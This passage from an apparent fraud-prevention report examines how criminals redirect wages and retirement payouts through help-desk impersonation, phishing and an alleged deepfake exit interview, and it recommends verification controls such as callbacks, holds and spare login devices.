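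The criminal already had the password to a shared mailbox at the facility. The investigators found no sign of phishing and assume that the password came from an earlier breach. He used the mailbox to choose a physician to target, then called the help desk posing as that physician. According to the investigator's summary of the call, he said he couldn't log in and had "patients they need to see right now". The help desk reset the physician's password and MFA.

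Reich (2026) adds in *Payroll Fraud Starts Before Payday* that the criminal read enough messages to learn how the physician spoke and who the physician reported to. This is plausible, but Reich's company sells a product for verifying such requests, and neither Binary Defense nor Briefly mentions it.

After the reset, the criminal registered new login devices and connected to the provider's virtual desktop, a company computer that staff operate remotely and that the payroll system trusted. Restricting payroll to the employer's own network would not have helped, because the criminal was already on it. He changed the bank details in Workday and logged in now and then to make sure the change had held. He did nothing else, so there were no odd emails or rules to hide messages, which are the signs that security teams usually watch for. According to Reich, the fraud was discovered when the physician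 asked about the missing pay.

### What a cloned voice would have added

The evidence grade for O-UNC-034, the Unit 42 case and the physician's paycheck case is "no synthetic media reported". The physician case has the clearest support, since the investigator called it "pure-play social engineering". But nobody has said whether a recording of that call exists, and the investigator's use of "basically" in describing the call suggests a paraphrase. Okta sees logins and device changes but presumably learns about the calls from its customers, so its silence about voices is weak evidence that none were synthetic.

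A clone of the physician's voice would probably not have helped the caller much, since the help desk worker apparently did not need to recognise anyone. The caller had a name, an urgent reason and some inside knowledge.

A caller's voice can still matter. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), from the security company Dataminr, reports that a criminal alliance offered women $500 to $1,000 for each call to a help desk and supplied a script. Miller-Osborn thinks the aim was to make the impersonations succeed more often, perhaps because a male caller can't easily pass for a female employee. Voice-changing software could serve the same purpose without the fee. The voice would only have to be plausible for someone with the employee's name, so the criminal would not need a recording of her.

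A true clone is useful when the voice is well known. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, writes for Google Cloud that attackers already clone executives' voices from public recordings and use the clones on help desk calls. He attributes this to Google's own research and client investigations but names no victim or date, so the claim can't be graded. A clone could also help a criminal persuade the employee's manager, who knows her voice, to vouch for her. It would not help if the help desk called the employee back, because the real employee would answer.

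### Resets without checks: Clorox and Cognizant

The most detailed public record of bad resets comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, filed against its help desk contractor, Cognizant, in July 2025 over a cyberattack in August 2023. The attack did not involve payroll, and the published accounts of the suit mention no synthetic voice, but they describe the calls one by one.

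According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, a caller asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The help desk worker told him to connect to the company network first, and he replied that he had no password for that either. In the transcript that Insurance Journal (2025) quotes, the worker answers, "OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?" The caller then said his MFA was not working, and the worker reset that too. Later that day he had the MFA and Okta password reset again and the phone number for the employee's login codes changed. Clorox says nobody ever verified his identity. He then used the same approach to take over the account of someone in IT security.

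Clorox claims $380 million in damages. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and blames Clorox's own security. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. Clorox says it has recordings of the calls, so a trial may settle what happened on them, though who was to blame is harder to settle.

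The worker allegedly failed to follow the rules, but the rules also had a weakness. Workers were supposed to use an identity tool called MyID. If it was unavailable, they were to ask for the manager's name and the account username. A prepared caller could have answered both questions, so following the backup rule might not have stopped him.

### Personal facts that do not count as proof

An employee number, a birth date, the last digits of a Social Security number and a manager's name are weak proof of identity because many people know them, the employee can't easily change them, and a criminal who learns them once can use them for years. The callers HC3 described gave the right Social Security digits and staff ID, which probably came from earlier data breaches and professional networking sites.

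*Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, tells help desks to reject any request that rests only on an employee ID, a Social Security number or a manager's name. The criminals Mandiant was tracking already had this information from past breaches. Google Cloud's earlier advice listed challenge questions alongside ID checks and on-camera verification.

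Asking more obscure questions doesn't help much. The Unit 42 investigators found that criminals often call several times just to learn what the help desk asks, then look up the answers. Even a question about a recent event, like the one that exposed the Ferrari caller, might have failed in the physician case because the criminal could read a shared mailbox.

Staff can still use such questions to turn callers away, as they can with a supposed executive. In 2023 Mandiant noticed that impostors often asked staff to repeat a question and then paused for a long time, probably while they searched their notes. It is therefore suspicious if a caller takes thirty seconds to name his own manager.

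### Reaching the employee and the manager

The AHA treats a callback to the number on record as the minimum check for any password reset or new device. HC3 warns that the caller may claim to be too busy to take a call. The help desk worker should then refuse the reset, since a person who urgently needs access can answer a phone. A callback can't work if the caller's phone is lost or broken, which is one of the most common honest reasons to call and also the excuse used by the callers HC3 described. The help desk then needs another check, and it should never accept a new number from the caller.

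The number on file also needs protection. At Clorox, the caller allegedly got the help desk to change the number that received the employee's login codes. If the help desk uses that record for callbacks, its next callback goes to the criminal. It is safer to keep callback numbers in a separate record that help desk staff can't edit, and to ignore any number that has changed in the last few weeks.

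Mandiant also recommends that the employee's manager approve the reset before it happens, through a channel that the help desk chooses. The help desk worker should find the manager in the staff directory and ask "Have you seen or spoken to Dr Lee today, and is she locked out?" rather than "Can we reset Dr Lee's account?", because a manager who knows nothing about the problem might say yes to the second question out of politeness. If the manager's only evidence is a text message from an unfamiliar number, the worker should refuse the reset.

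A manager may be asleep, traveling or not answering calls from IT, so each employee needs a second person who can vouch for them. The shift supervisor is often a better choice than the manager, because the supervisor may be standing next to the employee.

### A spare key, and people who have lost everything

The easiest approach is to prevent lockouts by having each employee enrol two devices on her first day, such as a phone and a security key that she keeps at home. If she loses one, she can log in with the other, and the help desk doesn't have to judge whether a caller is genuine. The remaining reset calls are also more suspicious, since losing both devices is unusual.

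The spare works only if the help desk can't easily bypass it. Diallo recommends that front-line staff have no power to reset passwords or change MFA devices. Instead, they would issue a temporary access code after verifying the caller. The employer can make the code expire, restrict it to certain devices or locations, require a second proof with it, and exclude administrators. If a criminal fools a help desk worker, the worker then gives away only a few hours of limited access. The advice comes from a company that sells such codes, but the reasoning applies to any vendor's system. Winterford similarly thinks outsourced help desks should not reset passwords without proper guardrails.

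Some employees really have lost everything, for example in a burglary. The AHA reports that one large health system that fell victim to this fraud now requires such employees to visit the help desk in person. Mandiant allows a live video call on which the employee holds a government ID next to her face, as a temporary measure for periods of high risk. A face swap or a forged document may defeat a video check, so the help desk should also get the manager's confirmation. A remote employee could also visit a nearby branch, where a local manager examines her ID.

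### Holding payroll changes after a reset

Binary Defense advises employers to look for bank details that change within 24 to 72 hours of a password reset, an MFA reset or a new device. An employer can also block such changes for three days after any of these events. This would inconvenience few employees, because people who have just lost a phone rarely need to change where their wages are paid right away.

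A patient criminal can wait out a three-day hold. The physician's thief kept returning to check on his change, and the changes in the Unit 42 case went unnoticed for weeks. So the hold is useful mainly because it gives the real employee time to notice. When a criminal resets her password, her old one usually stops working, and she will probably call the help desk at the start of her next shift. If staff see in the log that her password was already reset the day before and ask about it, they can catch the fraud before payday. Any second reset within a week should go to the security team. At Clorox, this rule would have flagged the calls on the first day.

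The hold is weakest when the employee is on leave and doesn't try to log in. Notices help if they go somewhere the criminal doesn't control. Clorox's procedure required the help desk to email both the employee and the manager after a reset, and Clorox says the help desk sent neither email. The employee's copy would have been of little use, since it could have gone to an inbox the criminal now controlled. A text to the employee's old phone number and a message to the manager are better. For employees on leave, the hold can last until they return.

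### What the checks cost

Neither HC3 nor the AHA says how long its recommended checks take. The figures below are rough planning estimates, which a help desk can replace by timing its own calls.

| Check | Help desk time | Employee's wait | Who gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to the number on file | 3–5 minutes | about 5 minutes | anyone whose phone is lost or broken |
| Manager or supervisor confirms | about 5 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours | night staff, people with absent managers |
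| Spare device already enrolled | none | a few minutes | anyone who left the spare elsewhere |
| Live video with ID and manager | 10–15 minutes | 15 minutes to several hours | people without a camera or ID at hand |
| Visit in person | about 10 minutes | 30 minutes to a day or more | remote and travelling staff |
| Three-day hold on bank details | none | none for ordinary work | someone whose old bank account has just closed |

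Suppose a company with 10,000 employees gets 20 requests a day for a full reset. A callback and a manager's confirmation add about 10 minutes of help desk time to each request, or 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, which is less than half of one worker's shift. If the manager takes half an hour to respond on average, the 20 employees lose a total of 10 hours of work. Spare devices for half the staff might cut both the help desk time and the lost work by about half.

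That is a small burden for the company on average, but it can be a larger one for particular employees. SecurityBuzz's *Okta Vishing Attacks Put Identity Help Desks in the Crosshairs* mentions sales calls, payroll tasks and executive meetings that a delayed reset can disrupt. Help desk workers are also under pressure, because their employers may measure how quickly they finish each call. McWalters argues that this measure, average handle time, pushes staff to put speed ahead of verification, and that companies should drop it for calls that involve identity. Otherwise, a worker who follows every step in the table will look slower than her colleagues.

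### The clinician with patients waiting

The December 2025 caller's story worked because a physician who can't open a patient's record has a better claim to an immediate reset than almost anyone. A help desk can't tell a real physician from an impostor by how urgent the caller sounds, but it can restore access to patient records without also giving the caller access to payroll.

The locked-out physician needs patient records on a hospital computer for the rest of her shift, while the thief impersonating her needs to reach the payroll system from somewhere else. A hospital can therefore issue a temporary code that works only on workstations inside the building, opens clinical systems but not payroll or email, can't enrol a new device and expires when the shift ends. The code must not work through the remote virtual desktop, which the thief used to get in. Before issuing it, the help desk calls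 the ward on its listed number and asks the nurse in charge whether the physician is there and locked out, which might take five minutes. After the shift, she can take her badge to the help desk for a full reset, and the hold on her bank details starts then.

A physician on call at home at three in the morning, with a dead phone and no spare security key, is a harder case. The help desk could accept a video check plus confirmation from the hospital's on-duty supervisor, who may know her face, and again open only the clinical systems. If the supervisor can't be sure, a colleague on site has to open the record and talk her through it on a landline, or she has to drive in. Hospital managers should decide this in advance with clinical staff, because otherwise a help desk worker will have to weigh a patient's safety against a security rule in the middle of a call. They can allow a senior clinician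 to override the rule for patient records, but never for payroll, because no emergency on a ward requires changing where a salary goes.

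## Changing the account into which wages are paid

Criminals can redirect wages without going through the help desk. Some steal an employee's login through a fake website and never speak to anyone, while others persuade HR or payroll staff to change the bank details.

### Storm-2657 and Storm-2755

Storm-2657 is Microsoft's name for a group that redirects salaries in the United States, particularly those of university staff. In a campaign in the first half of 2025, the group emailed staff links to fake sign-in pages. Some emails warned of an illness on campus and asked recipients to check their contact status. Others mentioned a misconduct report or news about pay and benefits. When an employee entered her password and MFA code, the criminals used both to get into her real account. Some accounts had no MFA, so the password was enough.

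From March 2025, the group used 11 compromised accounts at three universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. An email from a colleague's real account is easier to trust than one from a stranger. Microsoft does not say how many employees lost pay or how much was lost. At one organisation, 500 people received the same email and about 10% reported it as suspicious. Those 50 or so reports are enough for a payroll office to pause changes to bank details for everyone who received the email, if the security team tells payroll about them.

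Once inside a mailbox, the criminals set up a rule that hid or deleted emails from Workday, the HR system, so the employee did not see the warning Workday often sends when bank details change. They then opened Workday through single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for several systems, and changed the employee's bank details. They also registered their own phone numbers for the employee's multi-factor authentication, so they could log in again without the employee.

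The second group, Storm-2755, targeted employees in Canada, whatever their industry, according to Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755*. It got a fake Microsoft 365 sign-in page to the top of search results. The page passed each login through to the real site and kept the session token, a piece of data that a website issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A criminal who has the token is logged in as the employee and doesn't need her password or MFA code again.

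The criminals then emailed HR from the employee's mailbox, with the subject line "Question about direct deposit". An example email asked where to send a void cheque, whether the pay could go to a new account, and when the next payday was. A mailbox rule hid HR's replies from the employee. The group hoped that HR would change the account itself. In the one case where Microsoft confirmed a loss, HR instead replied with instructions for changing it, so the criminal logged in to Workday as the employee and redirected a paycheck. HR was right not to change bank details on the basis of an email, but it treated the email as a routine question. A phone call to the employee would have shown that somebody else was writing from her mailbox.

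Microsoft does not describe a cloned voice or other synthetic media in either campaign, so this report grades both "no synthetic media reported". Microsoft's evidence comes largely from sign-in, mailbox and HR system records, which would not show a phone call, but every step it describes could be done without one.

### Calls and emails to HR

In October 2026, the manager of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, wrote to all county employees about a caller who had contacted HR and claimed to need help accessing an account. WSOC TV's *Payroll hack attempt targets Mecklenburg County employees* (2026) reports that the caller gave employees' names, knew something about how the county operates, and used phone numbers the county could not trace. The county asked employees to check their payroll details. WSOC TV and Fogarty (2026), in *Mecklenburg County employees warned to check their banking information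 after hacking attempt*, both describe the incident as an attempt, but WSOC TV did not yet know whether anyone had lost money. The grade is "no synthetic media reported".

Asking everyone to check was a sensible first response because it works even if the employer doesn't know which records the caller was after, but it depends on thousands of people reading a letter and acting on it. Payroll can help by listing every bank change since the first suspicious call and phoning the employees whose details changed. The county has since tightened its payroll security, according to WSOC TV's *Mecklenburg County tightens security after payroll cyber threat* (2026).

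Criminals also email HR from outside the company. Abnormal AI's *AI-Generated Payroll Redirect Targeting HR Personnel* (2026) describes an email in which someone posing as an employee asked HR for a Direct Deposit Authorization Form. Abnormal AI, which sells email security, classes the text as AI-generated, though this is hard to prove for a short, polite email. AI-written text is not synthetic media, but it does mean that HR staff can no longer rely on clumsy wording to identify a criminal. A clerk who would never change an account because of an email might well send a blank form, and may trust the form when it comes back filled in.

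### The Telekom Malaysia charges

The clearest payroll case involving a deepfake was carried out by insiders, if the charges are true. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Mohd Hafiz Lockman, Mohd Yuzaimi Yusof and Khanh Thuong Nguyen, former senior managers at the American subsidiary of Telekom Malaysia, a large telecommunications company. *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes four schemes that allegedly took more than $20 million in total. Besides the payroll scheme, there were three others involving network capacity, a fake supplier and false expenses.

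In the payroll scheme, an employee left the subsidiary in 2020, and the managers allegedly kept his departure out of the company's records. From August 2020 to May 2025, they had his monthly salary paid into a bank account they controlled, which would make 58 payments. When they recorded his departure in 2025, HR staff in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, so the managers recruited a man to play the former employee. HR then asked for a video call, during which an AI program put the former employee's face over the man's own.

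Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud*, a blog post based on the indictment, adds that the first interview was a phone call in which the impostor read from a script praising the company. The post quotes the indictment as saying that two of the managers gave him "a photo of the face he was to use". One of them also bought him a good laptop.

This case is graded "alleged in a charge". All three managers denied the charges in June 2026, when prosecutors suggested that plea talks might begin, according to Law360's *Telecom Managers Deny $20M Fraud As Feds Float Plea Talks*. Telekom Malaysia's *TM INITIATED INTERNAL INVESTIGATION PRIOR TO DOJ ACTION* (2026) confirms that the company investigated the managers on suspicion of misconduct, dismissed them and gave its findings to the authorities, but it does not mention a deepfake.

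In this case, insiders deceived HR. In the Microsoft cases, a criminal took over the account of a real employee, who would eventually notice that her pay was missing. The former employee at Telekom Malaysia wasn't expecting any pay, so nobody was going to complain. The managers also ran the office where he had supposedly been working, while the HR staff who asked for the interview were in Malaysia. *SDNY's Recent Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy* (Cohen, Bhaskaran and Ansel, 2026) concludes from the public facts that this was employee theft and that the company was the victim.

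The face swap did not redirect any wages. Prosecutors say the managers collected the salary for almost five years without it and needed it only when HR wanted to see the man who had left. Software that detects fake faces might have exposed the fraud then, but most or all of the salary had already been paid.

It is unclear whether the interview led to the discovery. The blog's headline implies it did, but neither the prosecutors nor the company makes that connection. The blog also dates HR's request to 2026, whereas the prosecutors say it followed the managers' entry in 2025. If the call took place in 2025, HR probably believed it, because the managers kept their jobs until February 2026 and were allegedly still inventing expenses that January.

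HR was right to want more than a phone call. But the impostor could succeed only if HR reached him through contact details that the managers had supplied or could influence. HR could have used the personal phone number or email address from the man's original job application, if the parent company held a copy that the managers couldn't edit. According to Frank on Fraud, the man had moved to Malaysia, so HR might have been able to meet him in person.

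### No confirmed theft with an employee's cloned voice

As of early December 2026, no police force, court, employer or employee appears to have publicly confirmed a payroll redirection in which the criminal used a clone of an employee's voice. The large voice-cloning cases involve other targets. For example, the Manhattan charges of November 2026 are about the impersonation of executives and lawyers (Miller, 2026, *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*).

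Criminals probably seldom use AI to impersonate employees and redirect their wages. Payroll clerks at large employers, like help desk staff, rarely know the caller's voice, so there is little need to imitate it. Most employees also have no interviews or talks online to copy, and one person's wages are a small reward for the extra work.

Still, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about how often this happens, because few employers would publish the details of a theft of two paychecks. A cloned voice would be most useful at a small company, where the payroll clerk knows everyone. The clerk there should not treat a familiar voice on an incoming call as any proof of identity, and should call the employee back.

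### One route for every request

Employers can simplify the problem by accepting account changes only through the HR system, after a secure login. Payroll staff then politely direct everyone who asks by email, phone or chat to that system. They should also call the employee on the number on file, because the request may mean that someone else is using the employee's mailbox, as in the Storm-2755 case.

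Logins should be phishing-resistant, using a security key or passkey. Both check the site's address before responding, so a fake page gets nothing it can pass on to the real one. Microsoft recommends this kind of login especially for privileged roles, such as administrators. In payroll, the same reasoning applies to every employee, because each can redirect one salary. An employer who can't yet give everyone a key or passkey can start by requiring one for the page that holds the bank details.

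That page should also ask for the key again when the employee changes the account, even if they logged in an hour ago. Otherwise, a criminal with a stolen session could make the change. Microsoft's advice on Storm-2755 similarly includes limiting how long a session lasts before the user has to log in again. These measures don't help if the help desk has registered the criminal's device.

### Notices that the criminal cannot hide

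An email alone is not enough, just as after a login reset, so the HR system should also text the employee, and payroll should post a letter to her home. Notices should go to both the contact details on file a month earlier and any new ones, in case the criminal changed the record first.

The notice should name the new bank, give the last few digits of the account and the date of the first payment into it, and tell the employee what to do if she didn't ask for the change. It shouldn't contain a link, because Storm-2657's emails imitated messages from HR, and employees who get used to clicking links in payroll notices are easier to deceive. A payroll phone number that they can check in the staff directory is enough.

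A letter to the old address can endanger an employee who is leaving a violent partner, because moving wages out of a joint account is often one of the first steps and the letter may reveal it. She needs a confidential way to make the change, such as meeting in person with a named HR officer who checks her ID and stops the letter. Employers should set this up in advance and tell staff about it, because few people will explain why they need it after a form rejects their request.

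### Calling the employee back

Sardine, a company that sells fraud prevention software, advises employers to verify every direct deposit change through a separate channel and to alert the employee automatically. The separate channel is usually a callback, in which a payroll clerk calls the number on file and asks an open question, such as "Have you asked us to change anything about your pay?" If the employee says yes, the clerk asks for the name of the new bank and the last four digits of the account. The clerk should not read these details out for the employee to confirm, because a distracted employee may agree without checking them, and an impostor with the employee's phone would learn what to say.

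As with help desk callbacks, the clerk should distrust a recently changed phone number. If the number changed less than a month ago, the clerk can call the previous one or ask the employee's manager to bring her to the phone.

Payroll has a safe default that a finance department lacks when it receives an urgent order from an executive. If the employee doesn't answer the call to confirm the change, payroll keeps paying her wages into the old account and the clerk tries again the next day, so nobody has to decide whether to risk making the change unconfirmed.

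### Whose account is it?

The callback confirms that the employee wants a change. It can miss a wrong or fraudulent account number, so payroll should also check who owns the new account. An ACH test payment won't show this, but a lookup service can, if the employer's bank or payroll company offers one.

Many employers ask for a void cheque or a letter from the bank. These documents help prevent typing errors, but they are poor evidence of who owns the account. In the Storm-2755 email, the attacker asked where to send a void cheque, so a criminal may expect the request and have one ready.

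A mismatch between the names is a reason to ask questions, but it often has an innocent explanation. The employee may have married, use a shortened first name, or have her pay sent to a spouse's account. Employers can pay wages only into accounts in the employee's name, or allow exceptions that she signs for in person. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, since a criminal with enough stolen personal information may have opened an account in her name. The receiving bank is better placed than the employer to notice such an account. Sardine says that a personal account looks suspicious when it receives a payroll-sized sum from an unrelated employer and immediately sends it on.

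### Holding the change until the next pay cycle

Under a hold, the next paycheck still goes to the old account, and the new account takes effect on the payday after that. If an employer pays every two weeks, the employee has two to four weeks to object, minus the few days payroll needs to prepare the payments.

A hold achieves very little unless notice of the change reaches the employee. In the Unit 42 case, where the first sign of fraud was missing pay, a hold alone would only have postponed the employees' complaints by one payday. The criminal may also keep access during the hold. Microsoft found that Storm-2755's stolen sessions lasted about 30 days if the group did not extend them, which is longer than the hold.

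Some employees can't wait for the change to take effect, usually because their old account has closed. Payroll can offer them a paper cheque for one payday, which they collect in person with ID, or change the account immediately after the same ID check. Remote staff can go to a branch or have a manager confirm their identity on a video call that payroll arranges. New employees have no earlier account on file, so the employer has to check the first account they provide before their first payday.

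### The cost for an employer with 5,000 staff

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 a month legitimately change their bank details. If each callback takes six minutes, including looking up the number and noting the result, the calls take 10 hours a month. If 30 of those employees don't answer and need a second call of three minutes, the total rises to 11.5 hours.

At an assumed cost of $40 an hour for a payroll clerk, 10 hours cost $400 a month, or $4,800 a year, which is $4 for each change. Against this stand the wages that a criminal could redirect. Assume that an employee takes home $2,000 every two weeks and that two paychecks disappear before anyone stops the payments. One theft then costs $4,000, and the callbacks pay for themselves if they prevent 1.2 thefts a year, or about one for every 1,000 genuine changes. The result depends heavily on pay:

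| Take-home pay per payday | Loss over two paydays | Thefts a year that callbacks must prevent to cover $4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 2.4 |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | 1.2 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.48, or about one every two years |

The Unit 42 case involved three employee accounts. If a similar theft at this company diverted two $2,000 paychecks from each employee, it would cost $12,000, as much as two and a half years of callbacks. These wage and labour costs are illustrative. Nobody seems to have published how many change requests per thousand are fraudulent, but an employer can count its own. The comparison also leaves out the cost of investigating a theft and the trouble for an employee who can't pay her rent, both of which strengthen the case for callbacks.

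In theory, the wages at risk on a single payday are much larger, at $10 million for all 5,000 employees. To take a large share of that, a criminal would need to change hundreds of records, which would stand out against the usual 100 changes a month, or about five per working day. If 40 requests arrive in one day, payroll should stop processing all of them and call the security team.

Checking requests is harder in December. Payroll Professional's *December is the busiest season for payroll fraud* (2026), a warning to South African employers from a payroll software reseller, predicts that fraudulent change requests will peak as companies finalise bonuses and staff go on leave. The reseller's managing director, Rylin Subrayan, says payroll fraud "looks like a reasonable e-mail on a busy Thursday afternoon". The warning also advertises the reseller's services, but its reasoning is sound. A paycheck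 that includes a bonus is worth more to a thief, and the clerk has less time to check. Employers can set an earlier deadline, so that any change requested after, say, 1 December applies from January. If the company in the example gets a whole month's requests in the week before that deadline, it still needs only 10 hours of calls.

### Reports for someone outside payroll

Callbacks deal with one request at a time, but some frauds are easier to see across the whole payroll. The simplest report lists every bank account that receives the wages of more than one employee. Married couples and siblings who share an account will appear on it every month, and payroll can mark them as explained. When a new pair appears, payroll should call both employees, particularly if they have different surnames and work in different departments. Payroll should also compare wage accounts with the accounts of suppliers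 and former employees.

A second report lists bank changes made soon after a password reset, a new login device or a new phone number. These events are usually recorded in different systems, so neither the HR team nor the security team sees the whole sequence. Microsoft makes the same point about mailbox rules. It published a log in which somebody created a mailbox rule and changed the payroll details in Workday on the same day, 14 August 2025, though either entry alone could be innocent. The time of day may also help, because Storm-2755 renewed its stolen sessions at around 5 a.m. in the employee's time zone.

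When a report turns up a real theft, the employer needs to do more than change the password. Microsoft's instructions for Storm-2657 cases are to reset the password and end all active sessions, remove any login devices the criminal added, restore the bank details, and delete the mailbox rules. The criminal may still be logged in if staff don't end the sessions, and the employee won't see the next warning if the rules are left in place. The employer should also search the mailbox for messages the criminal sent, since Storm-2657 used each new account to attack more people.

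The person who reads these reports should not work in payroll. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida man accused of stealing more than $15K through payroll fraud* (July 2026) described a construction company's financial controller whom the sheriff's office accuses of diverting payroll deposits and altering his own benefits. An employee in that position might otherwise receive the reports. In a small business, the owner or an outside accountant can read them.

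### Employees who do not exist

A ghost employee is someone on the payroll who doesn't work for the employer. Some are invented, and others are real people who have left. The managers at Telekom Malaysia's subsidiary allegedly impersonated interns as well as employees to collect their pay. According to Frank on Fraud, one of the false interns was a manager's relative.

Controls on changes to bank details do little against ghost employees, because a callback reaches whichever number the insider entered, and the person who answers will confirm the new account. The employer has to establish that the employee exists and still works there, using evidence that the employee's manager doesn't control.

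Companies already have much of this evidence. Someone who works for a company logs in to its systems, takes holidays, appears in meetings and usually chooses some benefits. An auditor can list everyone who was paid in the last three months but didn't log in. Some will be on parental or sick leave, and a few will do jobs that need no computer, but the rest need an explanation. One man drew a salary for 58 months without taking a day off or opening an email, and he should have stood out on the first such list.

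Many employers ask managers to confirm their staff lists once or twice a year. This catches honest mistakes, such as a former employee nobody removed, but it fails when the manager is committing the fraud. Three senior managers acting together, as prosecutors allege, could all have signed the same false list. A distant subsidiary therefore needs an occasional headcount by someone from the parent company, who picks names from the payroll and asks to meet those people. For remote workers, the auditor can contact them using the details in the original hiring file and ask two colleagues from other teams what each person is working on.

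Adding someone to the payroll should also take two people, one in the hiring department and one in HR who has checked the new employee's documents directly. Employees should send their resignations to HR as well as to their manager, so that the manager can't quietly keep them on the payroll. HR can then write to the leaver's personal address to confirm the final day and last payment. In the 2020 Malaysian case, such a letter would have let the former employee reply that he had already left, provided the managers couldn't change the address.

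## Paying out a retirement, health or state benefit account

An employee usually notices missing wages on payday, but the owner of a retirement account may not look at it for months. A thief who gets into the account can ask for the whole balance at once. The request goes to the website or call centre of the recordkeeper, whose staff have almost certainly never met the owner.

### The theft from Paula Disberry

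Paula Disberry worked for Colgate-Palmolive from 1993 to 2004 and left her savings in the company's plan. By March 2020 she was 52, lived in South Africa and had just over $750,000 in the account, which she planned to leave untouched until she was about 65. Alight Solutions, the plan's recordkeeper, ran the website and the call centre. The fullest account of the theft is the federal judge's opinion in her lawsuit, *Disberry v. Emp. Relations Comm. of the Colgate-Palmolive Co* (McMahon, 2022). The judge took the facts from Disberry's complaint because the defendants had moved to dismiss the case before any evidence was presented, and the case never went to trial.

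| Date in 2020 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 29 January | A caller posing as Disberry asks the call centre to update her contact details. Alight posts a temporary PIN to her address in South Africa. |
| 24 February | The caller uses that PIN to set a permanent one and has Alight replace the phone number and email address on the account. |
| 9 March | The thief logs in to the website and adds a bank account in Las Vegas. |
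| 17 March | The thief changes the postal address to Las Vegas, requests the full balance online, then phones. The call centre explains that the plan does not pay by direct deposit and arranges a cheque. |
| 20 March | BNY Mellon, the bank that holds the plan's assets, posts the cheque to Las Vegas. |
| 27 March | Somebody cashes or deposits it. |
| 14 September | Disberry discovers that the money is gone. |

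The withdrawal came to $751,430.53, and the cheque to $601,144.42 after tax.

The recorded facts point to the posted PIN, rather than the caller's knowledge of Disberry, as the way into the account, though McMahon does not list the questions the call centre asked. Disberry never received the PIN and alleges that the thief, or an accomplice, stole it from her mail. Alight's own investigation found seven more calls and at least eleven login attempts in the first half of 2020, all of which failed because the person could not give the PIN, address, phone number or email address on file. Once the thief had the PIN, they could replace the details that these checks relied on.

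The evidence grade is "no synthetic media reported", and as in the help desk calls, a voice clone would have added little.

According to the complaint, Alight had to wait two weeks after a change of address before processing a payout, which might have prevented the loss. The cheque went out three days after the address changed, and ASPPA, an association of retirement plan professionals, quotes McMahon's remark that Alight allegedly broke this rule. The thief waited eight days between adding the bank account and asking for the money, which would have been just enough to get past a seven-day hold like Voya's. Nobody has said whether Alight had a similar rule for changes to bank details.

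Disberry's lawyers listed other warning signs, which ASPPA also quotes. The phone number, email address, postal address and bank account had all changed within two months. The new phone number and email address belonged to one country and the postal address to another. The request was for cash, which carried a 10% tax penalty because Disberry was under 59½. Moving the savings to another retirement account would have avoided the penalty. The person making the request had not contacted the plan's international benefits department, although the plan strongly recommended that members abroad do so. Together these signs were a good reason to phone the number that had been on file in January, even though each has an innocent explanation.

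Colgate-Palmolive's benefits committee argued that the law requires "prudence, not prescience" and that it did not know about the posted PIN, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Colgate-Palmolive Files Summary Judgment Motion for $750,00 Retirement Breach Lawsuit*. Alight said that its security was reasonable and that it had only carried out administrative tasks, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Alight Solutions Seeks Summary Judgement in 401(k) Theft Case*. PLANSPONSOR's *Motion Seeks to Hold Alight Liable for Theft of 401(k) Assets* reports that, a week before Alight filed that motion, Disberry's lawyers had argued that Alight knew its weaknesses from earlier thefts at other plans on the same platform. The last two articles date the cheque to September 2020, which is when Disberry discovered the theft. McMahon dropped BNY Mellon from the case because it had only followed Alight's instructions, but let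 the claims against the committee and Alight go ahead. The court dismissed the suit in September 2024 after a tentative settlement, according to Law360's *Disberry v. Employee Relations Committee of the Colgate-Palmolive Company et al*, so no court decided whether Alight's checks were good enough.

### How many companies know the answers

Security questions about personal details work only if a thief can't find the answers, and the companies that handle retirement plans can often share those details. For its February 2026 report, the GAO read the privacy policies of 21 recordkeepers and 10 asset managers. Fourteen of the 31 policies explicitly allowed the company to share members' data for marketing, and 15 more did not rule it out. Seventeen set no limit on selling the data. Most of the companies also collected information about members from outside sources, such as credit agencies and social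 media. The GAO did not trace any stolen account to this sharing, and its sample does not represent the whole industry.

The GAO counted at least 11 lawsuits between 2009 and 2024 in which members accused employers of letting plan companies use their data for unwanted marketing. It searched only for claims of that kind, so the count does not measure how often thieves empty accounts. Seven of the suits had settled by December 2024, and in five of those the employer agreed to add contract terms against such marketing.

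The GAO made one recommendation, that the Labor Department explain which information about members is private and when companies need written permission to use or share it. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and promised to consider the idea as resources permit. Its officials believe that the general legal duties of people who run a plan already deter misuse. The GAO lists the recommendation as open. It raised the findings again on its blog in August 2026, according to the consulting firm October Three. The department has acted on a 2021 GAO recommendation to state formally whether protecting plans against cyberattacks is part of a plan manager's legal duty, and the GAO now counts that as done.

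Employers can restrict the sharing of members' data without waiting for the department. One told the GAO that all its contracts forbid plan companies to share members' personal information without permission. Such contracts don't protect information that has already leaked. Russell Anderson, a financial crime specialist interviewed in Ring's *Retirement Fraud* (2022), said that criminals can buy personal data on "virtually everyone". A call centre is safer if it assumes that the thief knows every fact that another company also holds.

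Ring also interviewed Alison Salka, a co-author of a study in which most recordkeepers said that fraud begins with a breach of the member's email or computer, or of the employer's systems. A criminal who reads an employee's email to redirect her wages can probably find her retirement statements there too. An employer that discovers a payroll phishing campaign should therefore tell the recordkeeper the same day and name the affected employees, so that the recordkeeper can add checks to their accounts.

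### Cloned voices and older tricks

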